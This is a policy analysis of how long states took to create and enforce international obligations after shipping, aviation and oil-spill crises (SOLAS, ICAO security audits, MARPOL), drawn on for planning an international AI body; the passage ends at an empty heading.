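# How long states have taken to strengthen international institutions after crises, and how those lags compare with AI forecasts

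## What counts as the lag between a crisis and a new obligation?

International institutions have only the powers that states grant them, and states have often granted more after a disaster or an attack. The sinking of the Titanic led to the first international convention on ship safety, and reactor accidents, epidemics and hijackings have had similar effects in their own fields. Governments have sometimes acted within days and sometimes taken well over a decade, and some crises have so far produced no new duty. The delay matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because one proposal is to found an international body soon, with few powers, and strengthen it after future crises. That plan works only if states strengthen the body in time, and many forecasts of AI progress span years rather than decades.

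A reform has no single date, so the length of the lag depends on which date ends the count. The count starts from a shock (an accident, attack, outbreak or discovery) and can end at any of five dates. The first political commitment is the day a government publicly sets out to get a new common rule. Adoption is the day states agree on the final text. Entry into force is the day the text begins to bind the states that have accepted it. First use is the day someone exercises the new power or carries out the new duty, for instance by making a first inspection. Wide coverage comes when most of the states that matter to the problem have taken on the duty or undergone inspection. The lag to adoption can be a small fraction of the lag to wide coverage, and the dates do not always fall in this order.

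### How a text becomes a duty

Most of the gap between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force comes from the way states consent to treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines adoption as the act that fixes the form and content of a proposed text. Adoption does not bind states, and the signature that usually follows does not usually bind them either. States commonly sign "subject to ratification", according to *Conventions*, an explanatory page by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. A state that signs this way must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join, but it does not yet have to do what the treaty requires. Ratification is the formal consent that binds a state, and a government normally gives it after passing any domestic laws the treaty requires. A state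 that never signed can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Treaties commonly bind no state until a set number of states have ratified them. Reaching that number can take years because parliaments have other business.

Amending a treaty can be slower still. Under the older method, an amendment took effect only after a large share of the parties, usually two thirds, had explicitly accepted it. As more states joined, the number of acceptances needed rose, often above the number that had brought the treaty into force. States adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO none received enough acceptances to take effect.

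Under tacit acceptance, an amendment becomes binding on a set date unless enough parties object before then. The 1974 safety convention sets a standard period of two years, which IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can shorten to no less than one. Objections block most technical amendments only if they come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties owning at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally take effect in 18 to 24 months. States can use this procedure only if they already have a treaty to amend, which is one way earlier preparation shortens the lag. The 1974 convention itself had to be ratified, and IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* gives its adoption as 1 November 1974 and its entry into force as 25 May 1980, five and a half years later.

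Governments can also make non-binding commitments in a declaration, a plan or a voluntary standard. These can be quick because nobody has to ratify them. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not on what it is called. According to the United Nations guide, states often choose the word "declaration" to avoid creating obligations. But the British-Chinese Joint Declaration on Hong Kong of 1984 was a treaty.

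### The Titanic, date by date

The Titanic hit an iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank early the next morning, killing roughly 1,500 people. The United States responded first. *International Ice Observation and Ice Patrol Service*, by Bassett, the US Navy's hydrographer, reports that his office recommended an ice patrol and that the navy sent two scout cruisers, the Chester and the Birmingham. *May 19, 1912 in Naval History infographic* (Lonzanida, 2020) dates the assignment to 19 May, 34 days after the sinking. In 1913 the navy had no ships to spare, so two Revenue Cutter Service cutters took over, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol History*. The patrols were useful to every ship on the route, but they were a national measure that placed no obligation on other states and that Washington could have ended at any time.

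The US Congress made the first political commitment on 28 June 1912, when it proposed an international maritime conference on the safety of merchant ships in a joint resolution. Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and signed a convention on 20 January 1914. According to the National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, its 73 articles required a lifeboat place and a lifejacket for everyone on board, radio equipment, yearly safety certificates, and an international ice patrol. The Spectator (1914) marvelled that governments had agreed almost unanimously on such a technical subject in two months. The lag from the crisis to the convention's adoption was 21 months.

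First use followed within three weeks, although the convention was not due to take effect until 1 July 1915. The ice season would start before then, so on 31 January 1914 Britain, on behalf of the states concerned, asked whether the United States would start the patrol at once on the convention's terms, which split the cost among the 13 powers in fixed shares. The President ordered the service to begin on 7 February. According to Bassett, the patrol ran every year afterwards except 1917 and 1918.

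Britain ratified on 30 December 1914, after the war had begun, but the Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, attached a note reserving the right to delay enforcing parts of the convention until hostilities ended. The Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified the next day. *International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea* records that the President had sent the text to the US Senate on 17 March, but the United States never completed ratification, and neither did Germany, France or Italy.

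Sources disagree on whether the 1914 convention ever entered into force. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* lists it as in force on 1 July 1915, but IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* states that the war prevented it from entering into force. The first probably gives the formal date, while the second describes what happened in practice. Marine Review's *International Conference of 1929 Agrees on All Measures to Increase Safety* (1929) reported that no country had brought the convention fully into force, though individual countries had applied parts of it.

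In Britain, for example, Parliament passed an act in August 1914 to give effect to the convention from 1 July 1915, with a clause that let the King postpone the start by up to a year at a time. Hansard (1915) records a minister telling the House of Commons that an order of 2 June 1915 had moved the start to the beginning of 1916. The London Gazette (1928) printed another postponement, to 1 January 1930. The war explains the first delays, but it can hardly explain one made ten years after the fighting had stopped. The Spectator's *Safety at Sea* (1929) called the convention "both ineffective and out of date" and listed "boats for all" among the questions that a new conference would have to discuss, although governments had signed a text requiring exactly that fifteen years earlier.

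The new conference met in London in April 1929, and delegates of 18 governments signed a replacement on 31 May. Under its text, which Parliament attached to the *Merchant Shipping (Safety And Load Line Conventions) Act 1932* (1932), the convention would enter into force on 1 July 1931 if five governments had ratified it by then, or otherwise three months after the fifth ratification. Only Denmark and the Netherlands had deposited ratifications by that date, according to the list printed with *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1937), an American reprint of the treaty. Spain followed in June 1932, and eight governments, including Britain, Germany, France and Italy, deposited theirs together on 1 October 1932. The convention entered into force on 1 January 1933, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *International Convention for the Safety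 of Life at Sea with Annexed Regulations*.

Deciding when the convention had wide coverage takes some judgement. Eleven of the 18 signatories, a majority by number, were parties on the first day. But Japan and the Soviet Union ratified only in 1935, and the United States ratified on 7 August 1936, with its ratification taking effect three months later. It seems odd to call coverage wide without the United States when the convention grew out of a wreck on the way to New York, so the date of US entry is the better one to use.

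| Date | Event | Time since the sinking |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 1912 | US Navy assigns cruisers to ice patrol (national measure) | 34 days |
| 28 June 1912 | US Congress proposes a conference (first political commitment) | 74 days |
| 20 January 1914 | Adoption of the first convention | 1 year 9 months |
| 7 February 1914 | US President orders the shared-cost ice patrol to begin (first use) | 1 year 10 months |
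| 1 July 1915 | First convention in force on paper | 3 years 3 months |
| 31 May 1929 | Adoption of the replacement | 17 years 2 months |
| 1 January 1933 | Replacement enters into force | 20 years 9 months |
| 7 November 1936 | United States bound (wide coverage) | 24 years 7 months |

Popular accounts tend to use an endpoint near the top of this list. HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*, for example, places the reform "just two years" after the sinking. That is fair as a measure of the negotiation, but a convention that governments actually applied did not begin to bind them until almost nineteen years after that.

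### What the dates leave out

Even a full set of dates can mislead, because work on a rule may begin before the shock. In January 1909, for example, the liner Republic sank after a collision, and radio calls for help kept the loss of life small. Within a fortnight, according to a history of ship radio at earlyradiohistory.us, trade journals were calling for compulsory radio sets on passenger ships, and on 8 February President Roosevelt asked Congress to legislate. The radio chapter of the 1914 convention came 21 months after the Titanic sank but five years after the loss of the Republic first showed the need for it, so counting only from the Titanic makes the states look quicker than they were.

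Several crises can also contribute to one reform. The steamer Volturno burned in October 1913, a few weeks before the London conference opened, and people cited her loss in the debate about lifeboats. The conference adopted its convention about three months after the fire. That isn't a reasonable measure of the lag, since the conference was already planned, but it shows how counting from a later crisis can make the response look faster. This choice is harder to spot in less familiar cases.

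A duty can also be legally binding long before anyone complies. Britain ratified in 1914 and was still postponing its own act in 1928. The 1929 convention had a milder form of this problem, because its construction rules applied in full only to passenger ships whose keels were laid on or after 1 July 1931. For older ships, each government had only to consider improvements "where practicable and reasonable". Much of the fleet afloat in 1933 therefore escaped the new standard, and some ships would do so until they were scrapped. Enforcement rests with governments, as IMO has no power to enforce the conventions it looks after.

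### The counting rule

Comparing lags across aviation, shipping, nuclear energy, health, finance and security requires one rule for choosing the start date. Each lag starts on the day of the shock that governments gave as their reason for acting. If an earlier event had already prompted the work, its date appears beside the main one.

Each lag is named after its end point: adoption, entry into force, first use or wide coverage. The single figure for a case is the lag to entry into force, or the lag to first use if the body can act under existing powers without new ratification. These two lags suit the AI proposal because a body meant to grow after a crisis needs powers it can use, and a signed text awaiting ratification does not provide them. The lag to adoption has its own column because it measures how long governments needed to agree.

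This report records national measures and non-binding commitments with their dates, but does not count them as the end of the lag. A text that is in force only on paper does not end it either, so the lag runs until a working replacement takes effect. The Titanic case is therefore listed as 1 year 9 months to adoption and 20 years 9 months to entry into force, with the nominal 1915 date in a footnote. Any claim of wide coverage needs a list of the states included. A crisis that has produced no new obligation stays in the comparison as an unresolved case, with a lag longer than the time elapsed so far. Leaving such cases out would bias the record towards fast responses, since the slowest ones have not happened yet.

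## How did aviation get mandatory security audits fourteen months after 11 September 2001?

Fourteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the International Civil Aviation Organization began inspecting airport security under a programme meant to cover all of its member states. By the end of 2007 it had inspected 181 of them. The organization acted under powers it already held, so no parliament had to ratify anything first. The counting rule therefore measures this case by its lag to first use, which is the time from the attacks to the first inspection.

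### What ICAO had before the attacks

States founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its members (188 in 2004) normally meet in an Assembly every three years. Between sessions, a smaller Council of elected states does most of the governing. The Council also writes the standards in the convention's annexes, including Annex 17, which covers security measures such as screening passengers and baggage.

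These standards bind states without ratification. Under Article 90 of the convention, the Council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard becomes effective after a set period unless a majority of member states object. The procedure resembles tacit acceptance in shipping, except that a single state can opt out fairly easily, though Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO of how its practice differs from the standard.

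ICAO had no reliable way to check whether states followed the standards. In February 1989, two months after a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, it began a voluntary scheme under which it could evaluate security only in states that asked for help. Biernacki's *The ICAO Aviation Security Programme* counts 120 evaluations. According to ICAO, they revealed "a significant shortfall in compliance worldwide", so the weakness was already known in September 2001.

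Work on safety, which protects against accidents rather than attacks, was further along. ICAO had a safety audit programme that covered every member state, and FlightGlobal dates the programme to January 1999.

### From the attacks to the first audit

ICAO's Assembly was already due to meet in Montreal two weeks after the attacks. It unanimously adopted Resolution A33-1 before closing on 5 October, so ICAO's first political commitment took at most 24 days. The UN Security Council had acted even sooner. ICAO's commitment was weak, because the resolution, as published in *Resolutions Adopted at the 33rd Session of the Assembly*, told ICAO's Council only to "consider" setting up security audits. It also asked for a review of Annex 17 and the existing security treaties, and for a conference of ministers, in 2001 if possible.

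The conference missed that target and met on 19 and 20 February 2002, with participants from 153 states. Ministers went further than the Assembly had, calling for "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits of all members. On 14 June the Council approved a Plan of Action that included the audits, and ICAO opened an audit unit in July. ICAO dates the first audit to November 2002. The only 2002 audit listed in ICAO (2004) is of Entebbe airport in Uganda, in November and December.

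Coverage grew slowly at first. The same list shows 20 states audited by the end of 2003 and 45 by 31 July 2004. The 45 included China but not the United States, where all four hijacked flights had taken off, nor Britain, France, Germany, Japan or Russia. The pace then rose to around 40 audits a year, and ICAO counts 181 states audited by the end of 2007. It says the other nine were not audited because of UN security restrictions on travel, not because they refused.

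If ICAO kept to the schedule it set in 2004, it had audited more than half of its members by late 2005. But it isn't clear when the largest aviation states were audited, so the end of 2007 is a safer date for wide coverage. That is a lag of 6 years 3 months after the attacks.

ICAO changed its security standards faster than it built the audits. The Council adopted Amendment 10 to Annex 17 on 7 December 2001, 87 days after the attacks, and states had to apply it from 1 July 2002. It added rules on cockpit protection, armed officers aboard aircraft, background checks and sharing information about threats. It also addressed domestic flights, as all four hijacked aircraft were on domestic routes. States had until 1 January 2006 to start screening hold baggage. Amendment 10 is the part of the response that most clearly created new obligations, and it took effect about ten months after the attacks.

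### Why nobody had to ratify anything

The audits measured how well governments met the standards in Annex 17. Governments already had to meet these standards, so the audits placed no new demands on how they ran their airports. ICAO officials based their 2004 draft resolution to continue the programme on Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, which has required states since 1944 to collaborate in making their rules and practices uniform.

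Inspectors still needed each state's permission to enter, so ICAO sent every government a standard memorandum of understanding to sign four to six months before the planned visit. Under the 2004 draft, the Assembly would "urge" all members to sign. The audits were therefore mandatory under ICAO policy but legally required consent. Governments did consent, so this requirement hardly slowed the programme.

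The safety audits saved time too. ICAO took most of the security programme's principles from them, including universality, consistency and respect for sovereignty, and added confidentiality. Biernacki also names as a model the audits run by a regional body, the European Civil Aviation Conference. ICAO still had to produce a security audit manual, a questionnaire, a training course and examinations for auditors, yet the first visit came only five months after the Council's approval. A young AI body could match that speed only if states had already given it standards to inspect against and some practice at inspecting.

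One of the tasks in Resolution A33-1 did call for a treaty, and it went much more slowly. The Assembly had asked for an urgent review of the existing conventions on aviation security, which deal mainly with criminal offences. Nearly three years later, ICAO's *Developments Since the 33rd Session of the Assembly* (2004) reported that a completed Secretariat study had found gaps in the five conventions. They did not adequately cover suicide attacks or the use of an aircraft as a weapon, and had no specific provisions on the people who organize and direct an attack. Recommendations for amendments were still to come. States adopted a new treaty, the Beijing Convention, on 10 September 2010, and it entered into force on 1 July 2018.

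### What the programme cost and who paid

Shortly before the Council approved the Plan of Action, Learmount reported that it would cost $17 million over 2002–2004. ICAO was asking states to give $15 million of this voluntarily. The United States had pledged $1 million and Canada $220,000.

By 31 July 2004, 53 of the 188 members had paid a total of $10.8 million, about 70% of what ICAO had suggested. The United States had given a third of the money, and together with Japan and France it had given about three fifths.

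The audits were cheap. ICAO planned to complete 60 by the end of 2004 and expected to spend $4.3 million on them by then, or about $72,000 each including start-up costs. The full cost was probably higher, because states lent some of the auditors.

The Assembly had asked in 2001 for more stable funding. In 2004 the Council considered adding $3 million for security to the regular budget, which all members pay for, but decided it could not afford to. ICAO said the plan remained "heavily dependent on voluntary contributions" in 2005–2007. Voluntary money let ICAO start without waiting for a new budget, but it also meant that a universal programme relied on a few governments. ICAO admitted that early worries about funding and delays in hiring had caused some problems.

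### What the audits could not do

A typical audit took a team of four people eight days. More than 90% of states had only one airport inspected in the first round, and no state had more than three. The team briefed the government before leaving, and ICAO sent a confidential report within 60 days. The government then had 60 days to submit a plan for correcting any faults the audit found.

ICAO could do little if a state never submitted its plan or didn't carry it out, because it had no power to fine states or close airports. Learmount noted before the programme began that ICAO would have to rely on a careless state's fear that other countries might ban or restrict its flights. But ICAO told other governments only which states and airports it had audited, not what it had found. A government could share its own report, and those with the worst results presumably had the least reason to do so.

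ICAO kept the security audit reports confidential. There is a good argument for this, since a public list of poorly guarded airports would help an attacker, but secrecy weakened the only pressure available. Under ICAO's safety programme, a report became public if a state had done nothing by the time of a follow-up check, and Learmount had raised the possibility that the security audits would work the same way. The difference between the two programmes later grew. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported that the release of summaries of current safety audits would become compulsory on 23 March 2008.

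In 2007 the United States submitted a paper to the ICAO Assembly, *The Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP)*, which argued for giving member states more information. The paper reported that a few states had made little or no progress in fixing the faults auditors had found. By then ICAO had set up an internal board to review the audit results of states with serious shortcomings.

The evidence that the audits improved security is encouraging, but it comes mostly from ICAO and confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check. ICAO told its Assembly in 2007 that average compliance with Annex 17 had risen markedly in most states. It made 172 follow-up visits between 2005 and 2009 and found significant improvement, but says a "substantial amount of work remained" before states fully met the standards. ICAO did not revisit some states because they had produced no plan or made no progress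 with one, so the visits probably give too favourable a picture. When ICAO later issued its first global security plan, the head of the airlines' trade association was still warning that 40% of countries had failed to introduce basic security measures, according to Travel Weekly's *Iata urges countries to adopt new global aviation security plan*.

### The same organization with slower instruments

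ICAO was slower after two earlier disasters. Each led its members to write new treaty law, which took many years to come into force.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. States agreed on an amendment to the Chicago Convention on 10 May 1984, just over eight months later. Under the new Article 3 *bis*, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. According to ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, the amendment entered into force on 1 October 1998, fifteen years and one month after the shooting.

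Ratification caused almost all of the delay. An amendment to the Chicago Convention takes effect only when a fixed number of states, at least two thirds of the membership, have ratified it. Fifty states had ratified Article 3 *bis* by the end of 1988. The next 52 took almost ten years, and the amendment entered into force on the day Guinea deposited the 102nd ratification. South Korea had ratified in February 1985 and the Soviet Union in August 1990. ICAO now lists 164 parties, which do not include the United States or India. Latest Laws (2023) reported that the Indian cabinet had approved ratification in February 2023.

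The Lockerbie bombing killed 270 people on 21 December 1988. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010), the bombing led ICAO's Council to take up the problem of plastic explosives, which are hard to detect. The convention that followed requires states to ban the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives, meaning those without an added chemical that detectors can pick up. States must also stop unmarked explosives from crossing their borders and control existing stocks.

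ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention* dates the convention's adoption to 1 March 1991, at the end of a conference of less than three weeks, and its entry into force to 21 June 1998, nine and a half years after the bombing. Only 35 states were bound on the first day, according to the dates in ICAO's *Convention sur le marquage des explosifs plastiques et en feuilles*. The United States, whose airline had lost the aircraft, and Britain, where it came down, did not ratify until April 1997. Russia, which makes plastic explosives, joined only in 2007.

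The drafters included a faster procedure for technical details. If fewer than five parties object within 90 days to a change in the list of marking chemicals, the change takes effect 180 days later. States have used this procedure twice, for changes that took effect in 2002 and 2005.

| Shock | Instrument | Lag to adoption | Lag to force or first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines flight 007, 1983 | Article 3 *bis* (treaty amendment) | 8 months | 15 years 1 month |
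| Lockerbie, 1988 | Plastic explosives convention (new treaty) | 2 years 2 months | 9 years 6 months |
| 11 September 2001 | Amendment 10 to Annex 17 (Council standard) | 3 months | 10 months |
| 11 September 2001 | Security audits (Council programme) | 9 months | 14 months (first use) |
| 11 September 2001 | Beijing Convention (new treaty) | 9 years | 16 years 10 months |

### How much the choice of instrument explains

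States agreed on the text of Article 3 *bis* slightly faster than the Council approved the audit plan, so governments do not seem to have cared less about the Korean airliner, at least in the first year. The two cases differ because Article 3 *bis* then took fourteen years to ratify, a step the audits did not need.

The larger shock in 2001 could explain part of the gap, but it can't explain most of it. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and frightened passengers around the world, yet the Beijing Convention, which was a response to the same attacks, took longer to enter into force than either of the earlier treaties. Similarly, ICAO had its voluntary evaluations running within two months of the Lockerbie bombing, while the treaty took almost a decade.

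Crises also don't seem to speed up ratification much. In October 2016 ICAO's members signed an amendment to enlarge the Council from 36 states to 40, a routine change that no disaster had prompted. CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Ecuador had become the 128th state to ratify, which brought the amendment into force. The amendment took under ten years from signature to enter into force, several years less than Article 3 *bis*.

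The comparison is weaker evidence that the audits were a better choice, because some of their speed came from how little ICAO asked of governments. The ban on firing at airliners limits what a country's air force may do, and the explosives convention requires factories to change a product. For the audits, ICAO asked a government to receive four visitors for eight days and read a private report. If ICAO had sought a right to enter without consent, or the power to punish, it would probably have needed a treaty and waited years for it.

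The date a treaty entered into force can also be a poor guide to when states changed their behaviour. In Article 3 *bis*, states "recognize" that they must not shoot at civil aircraft, which implies that they already had this duty, so a government may have seen little urgency in ratifying. A state could also require its factories to mark explosives before it joined the convention, and in 2001 the Assembly was still asking states outside the convention to require this.

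The 14 months also leave out the preparation. When the attacks came, ICAO had spent more than a decade on voluntary evaluations and had been running safety audits for over two years. The lag starts on 11 September because governments gave the attacks as their reason for acting, but the Lockerbie bombing of December 1988 is also a relevant starting date, and mandatory security audits came almost fourteen years after it.

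## Why did rules on oil pollution from ships take sixteen years?

The tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England on 18 March 1967. MARPOL, the main convention that followed, took effect on 2 October 1983, sixteen and a half years later. After spills in 1989, 1999 and 2002, stricter tanker rules took effect in about two and a half to four and a half years. Most of the delay after the Torrey Canyon came from waiting for governments to ratify MARPOL, a step the later rules did not need.

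### From the wreck to a text

The *Torrey Canyon* was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil when it struck the Seven Stones reef, between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End, according to i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. It lost its whole cargo, in the largest oil spill recorded up to that time. IMO's Council held an extraordinary session and drew up a plan of action.

States settled some of the legal questions first. In 1969, less than three years after the wreck, they adopted two conventions. One allows a state to act against a foreign ship on the high seas if an accident creates a grave risk of oil pollution, and the other covers liability for the damage. They adopted another convention, on a compensation fund, in 1971.

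Rules to prevent pollution took longer, partly because states set out to cover much more than wrecks. Routine work on ships put more oil into the sea than accidents did, according to IMO's 1998 history, *MARPOL*. Crews washed out empty cargo tanks with water and pumped the oily mixture overboard. A 1954 convention banned this near land, but many governments thought the convention inadequate as tankers grew. In 1969 IMO's Assembly decided to call a conference on a replacement. The conference ran from 8 October to 2 November 1973, according to IMO's *History of MARPOL*. Representatives of 71 states adopted MARPOL on the last day, 6 years 7 months after the wreck.

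IMO did this work without a formal mandate. Its 1948 founding convention did not mention marine pollution. Members agreed in 1975 to add the subject to IMO's purposes, but the change took effect only in 1982. IMO had set up a Marine Environment Protection Committee and produced the treaty long before then, so the lack of a mandate does not seem to have hindered it much.

### Why so few states ratified

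MARPOL could not enter into force until 15 states that together had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had done so, and they had less than 1% of the tonnage between them. States with small fleets could not meet the tonnage condition without the large shipping states, whose shipowners would have to pay for much of the new equipment.

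The rules on chemicals were a major obstacle. A state could opt out of three of MARPOL's five annexes, those on packaged goods, sewage and garbage, but it had to accept both Annex I, on oil, and Annex II, on chemicals carried in bulk. Annex I built on the 1954 convention, while Annex II regulated discharges that no treaty had controlled before.

Annex II sorted about 250 substances into four categories by hazard. Ships could not discharge the most dangerous ones at sea, even as tank washings. For some of the others, the crew had to calculate how much chemical remained in a tank, using the tank's surface areas and the chemical's physical properties. They then had to work out a suitable ship speed and discharge rate. IMO later concluded that on a ship carrying many different chemicals, this would have kept one crew member busy almost full time.

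Governments also had to make sure that ports could take the waste. Facilities for chemicals cost more than those for oil because the waste is more varied and there is little chance of recycling it. The convention did not make clear whether loading or unloading ports should provide the chemical facilities, so each could reasonably wait for the other. Oil tankers do most of their cleaning on the empty voyage to collect a cargo, so oil-exporting countries needed the largest facilities for oil waste. In 1998 several important exporters had still not ratified, and IMO thought the cost might be one reason.

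### How the 1978 Protocol removed the obstacle

A series of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977, mostly in or near US waters, brought governments back to the subject. The Argo Merchant ran aground off Massachusetts in December 1976 with 27,000 tons of oil, less than a quarter of the Torrey Canyon's cargo, but the slick threatened New England's resorts and fishing grounds. In May 1977 the United States led a request to IMO's Council for further tanker rules. The Council called a conference, where delegates from 61 states adopted a Protocol. The conference closed on 17 February 1978, nine months after the US request and 14 months after the Argo Merchant grounded.

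The Protocol modified and absorbed the 1973 convention, which had not yet entered into force, so governments had one combined instrument to ratify. Annex II, which covered chemicals, would not bind anyone until three years after the Protocol entered into force. This let governments accept the oil rules first and gave them time to solve the problems with chemicals.

The Protocol made the oil rules stricter. The 1973 text had required separate ballast tanks on new tankers above 70,000 tons deadweight (the weight a ship can carry), so that ballast water would never touch oil. The Protocol lowered that limit to 20,000 tons for new crude oil carriers and required new tankers above that size to have equipment for washing their tanks with crude oil, which leaves less residue. States that had not ratified the milder oil rules now ratified these, which suggests that the chemical rules had deterred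 them from ratifying earlier.

But political pressure to ratify grew at the same time. The United States made clear that it would write the new requirements into its own law. IMO reports that this helped push other maritime states, which wanted to keep their shipowners competitive, towards ratifying. In March 1978, a month after the conference, the Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and lost 223,000 tons of crude oil, nearly twice as much as the Torrey Canyon. It's hard to say how much each of these contributed. Even with all of them, the combined convention didn't have enough ratifications until October 1982, and it entered into force a year later.

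Postponing Annex II also turned out to be sensible because governments that ratified the original text promptly would have taken on duties that ships could hardly carry out. After IMO adopted procedures for applying the annex in 1983, several states tried them out and found that the requirements were too complex for crews and that ports generally lacked the necessary facilities. In December 1985, ten months before the annex was due to become binding, IMO adopted major changes that simplified the discharge procedures and required ships to empty their tanks more thoroughly. Some of the delay therefore came from a poor draft rather than from governments' reluctance.

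### What changed before the convention was in force

Shipbuilders began following the rules before the treaty entered into force in 1983. The convention and the Protocol each defined a "new" tanker by dates fixed in the text, regardless of when the treaty took effect, so an owner who ordered a non-compliant tanker in the late 1970s risked having to alter it later. According to IMO, all tankers built after those dates already met the requirements.

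Some cleaner practices also saved money. Many tankers used a method called "load on top" because it wasted less oil. The crew pumps tank washings into a special tank, lets the oil and water separate, discharges the water and loads the next cargo on top of the remaining oil.

The US National Research Council's Marine Board estimated that oil entering the sea from shipping fell from about 1.47 million tons in 1981 to 568,800 tons in 1989, and it credited MARPOL with a substantial effect. The convention was in force for most of those years, so the figures cannot show how much had improved during the wait. They do suggest that the treaty was worth having, although the savings from load on top make it hard to credit MARPOL with the whole decline.

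One advantage of the tonnage condition was that MARPOL could not enter into force with only a few small fleets. If wide coverage means half of the world's merchant tonnage, MARPOL reached it on the day it entered into force. Covering the states that load oil took longer, as some exporters had still not joined in 1998. IMO's *Contexte sur les pétroliers à double coque*, which uses fleet figures from November 2009, lists 146 countries as parties, together holding 99% of world tonnage.

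### The later spills

The Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about a fifth of its 1.26 million barrels of crude oil. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required tankers calling at US ports to have double hulls, which put a second wall between the cargo and the sea so that a hole in the outer wall need not release oil. The United States also asked IMO to adopt the same rule for tankers worldwide.

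Agreement took three years because the oil industry objected to the cost of refitting existing tankers and several states wanted IMO to accept alternatives to double hulls. IMO commissioned a comparison, which found in January 1992 that a design with an extra deck at mid-height was equivalent overall to a double hull. In March, IMO's environment committee adopted a rule requiring double hulls or an approved alternative, and the rule entered into force in July 1993. Existing single-hull tankers had up to 30 years from delivery to comply. European Union (2002), a regulation on single-hull tankers, gives 2026 as the last deadline under that schedule.

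The Erika sank off the French coast in December 1999. On 27 April 2001, IMO's committee adopted a faster timetable that would phase out most single-hull tankers by 2015. The resolution, IMO's *Amendments to the Annex of the Protocol of 1978*, and the EU regulation both give 1 September 2002 as the date the timetable would enter into force. A later summary, IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, gives 2003, which appears to be a mistake.

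In November 2002 the Prestige sank off Spain with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. On 4 December 2003 the committee brought the general deadline forward to 2010 and banned single-hull tankers of 5,000 tons deadweight and above from carrying heavy oil, both with exceptions (European Union, 2004). The changes entered into force on 5 April 2005 (IMO, *Amendments to Annex 1 of MARPOL 73/78*).

States used a similar procedure for maritime security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In December 2002 a conference adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code through amendments to the 1974 convention on safety at sea. The code entered into force in July 2004, nearly three years after the attacks. New aviation security standards took only ten months after the same attacks, but the code was still much faster than MARPOL.

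| Shock | Instrument | Lag to adoption | Lag to force | From adoption to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon, March 1967 | MARPOL (new treaty) | 6 years 7 months | 16 years 6 months | 9 years 11 months |
| Argo Merchant and other accidents, from December 1976 | 1978 Protocol | 1 year 2 months | 6 years 10 months | 5 years 7 months |
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | Double-hull rules | 3 years | 4 years 3 months | 1 year 4 months |
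| Erika, December 1999 | Faster phase-out | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 9 months | 1 year 4 months |
| 11 September 2001 | Ship and port security code | 1 year 3 months | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 7 months |
| Prestige, November 2002 | Second acceleration and heavy-oil ban | Just over 1 year | 2 years 5 months | 1 year 4 months |

### What tacit acceptance explains

The last four rows have similar gaps between adoption and entry into force because tacit acceptance largely fixed them in advance. Article 16 of MARPOL, reprinted in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986), sets out the steps for technical rules. IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before a committee considers it, and the parties present can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. Governments then have at least ten months to object. If too few object to block the amendment,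 it enters into force six months after that period ends. The threshold for blocking is almost the same as in the 1974 safety convention.

The minimum is therefore 16 months from adoption, or 22 months from the date IMO circulates the proposal. IMO has kept close to that minimum. Two less dramatic amendments, on port inspections in 1994 and tanker stability in 1997, also took 16 or 17 months. MarineLink reported that after the Erika spill, IMO brought its committee meeting forward to April 2001 to save time. According to a notice on AustLII, an Australian legal database, September 2002 was the earliest date the convention allowed for the new rules to take effect.

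The clearest sign that the procedure mattered is how long an amendment took without it. In 1969 states amended the 1954 convention to bring in load on top, a method that the oil industry had invented and that owners profited from. There was little to object to, yet the amendment did not enter into force until 1978. The post-Erika amendment, which used the procedure, took 16 months even though it forced owners to convert or retire tankers early.

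MARPOL's optional annexes were also slow to take effect, since each needed separate ratification. The annex on garbage entered into force on 31 December 1988, fifteen years after adoption, and the one on packaged goods on 1 July 1992, after more than eighteen. The sewage annex was still not in force in September 1998, almost 25 years after adoption, because the states that had ratified it had only 42.5% of world tonnage.

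The later lags somewhat overstate how much the procedure sped things up, because they were shorter partly due to the decisions being smaller. After the Erika and the Prestige, governments were mostly changing dates in a timetable they had already agreed in principle. The double-hull rule itself was a much bigger step and took three years to negotiate. The United States had already asked for double bottoms in 1973 and double hulls in 1978, and had failed both times.

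A first treaty can take a long time, and states can tighten it quickly only once it is in force. The Amoco Cadiz spill came a month after states adopted the 1978 Protocol, and even after a disaster of that size the Protocol did not take effect for another five and a half years. A new AI body would face the same problem if the first serious crisis came while governments were still ratifying its treaty.

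### States that threatened to act alone

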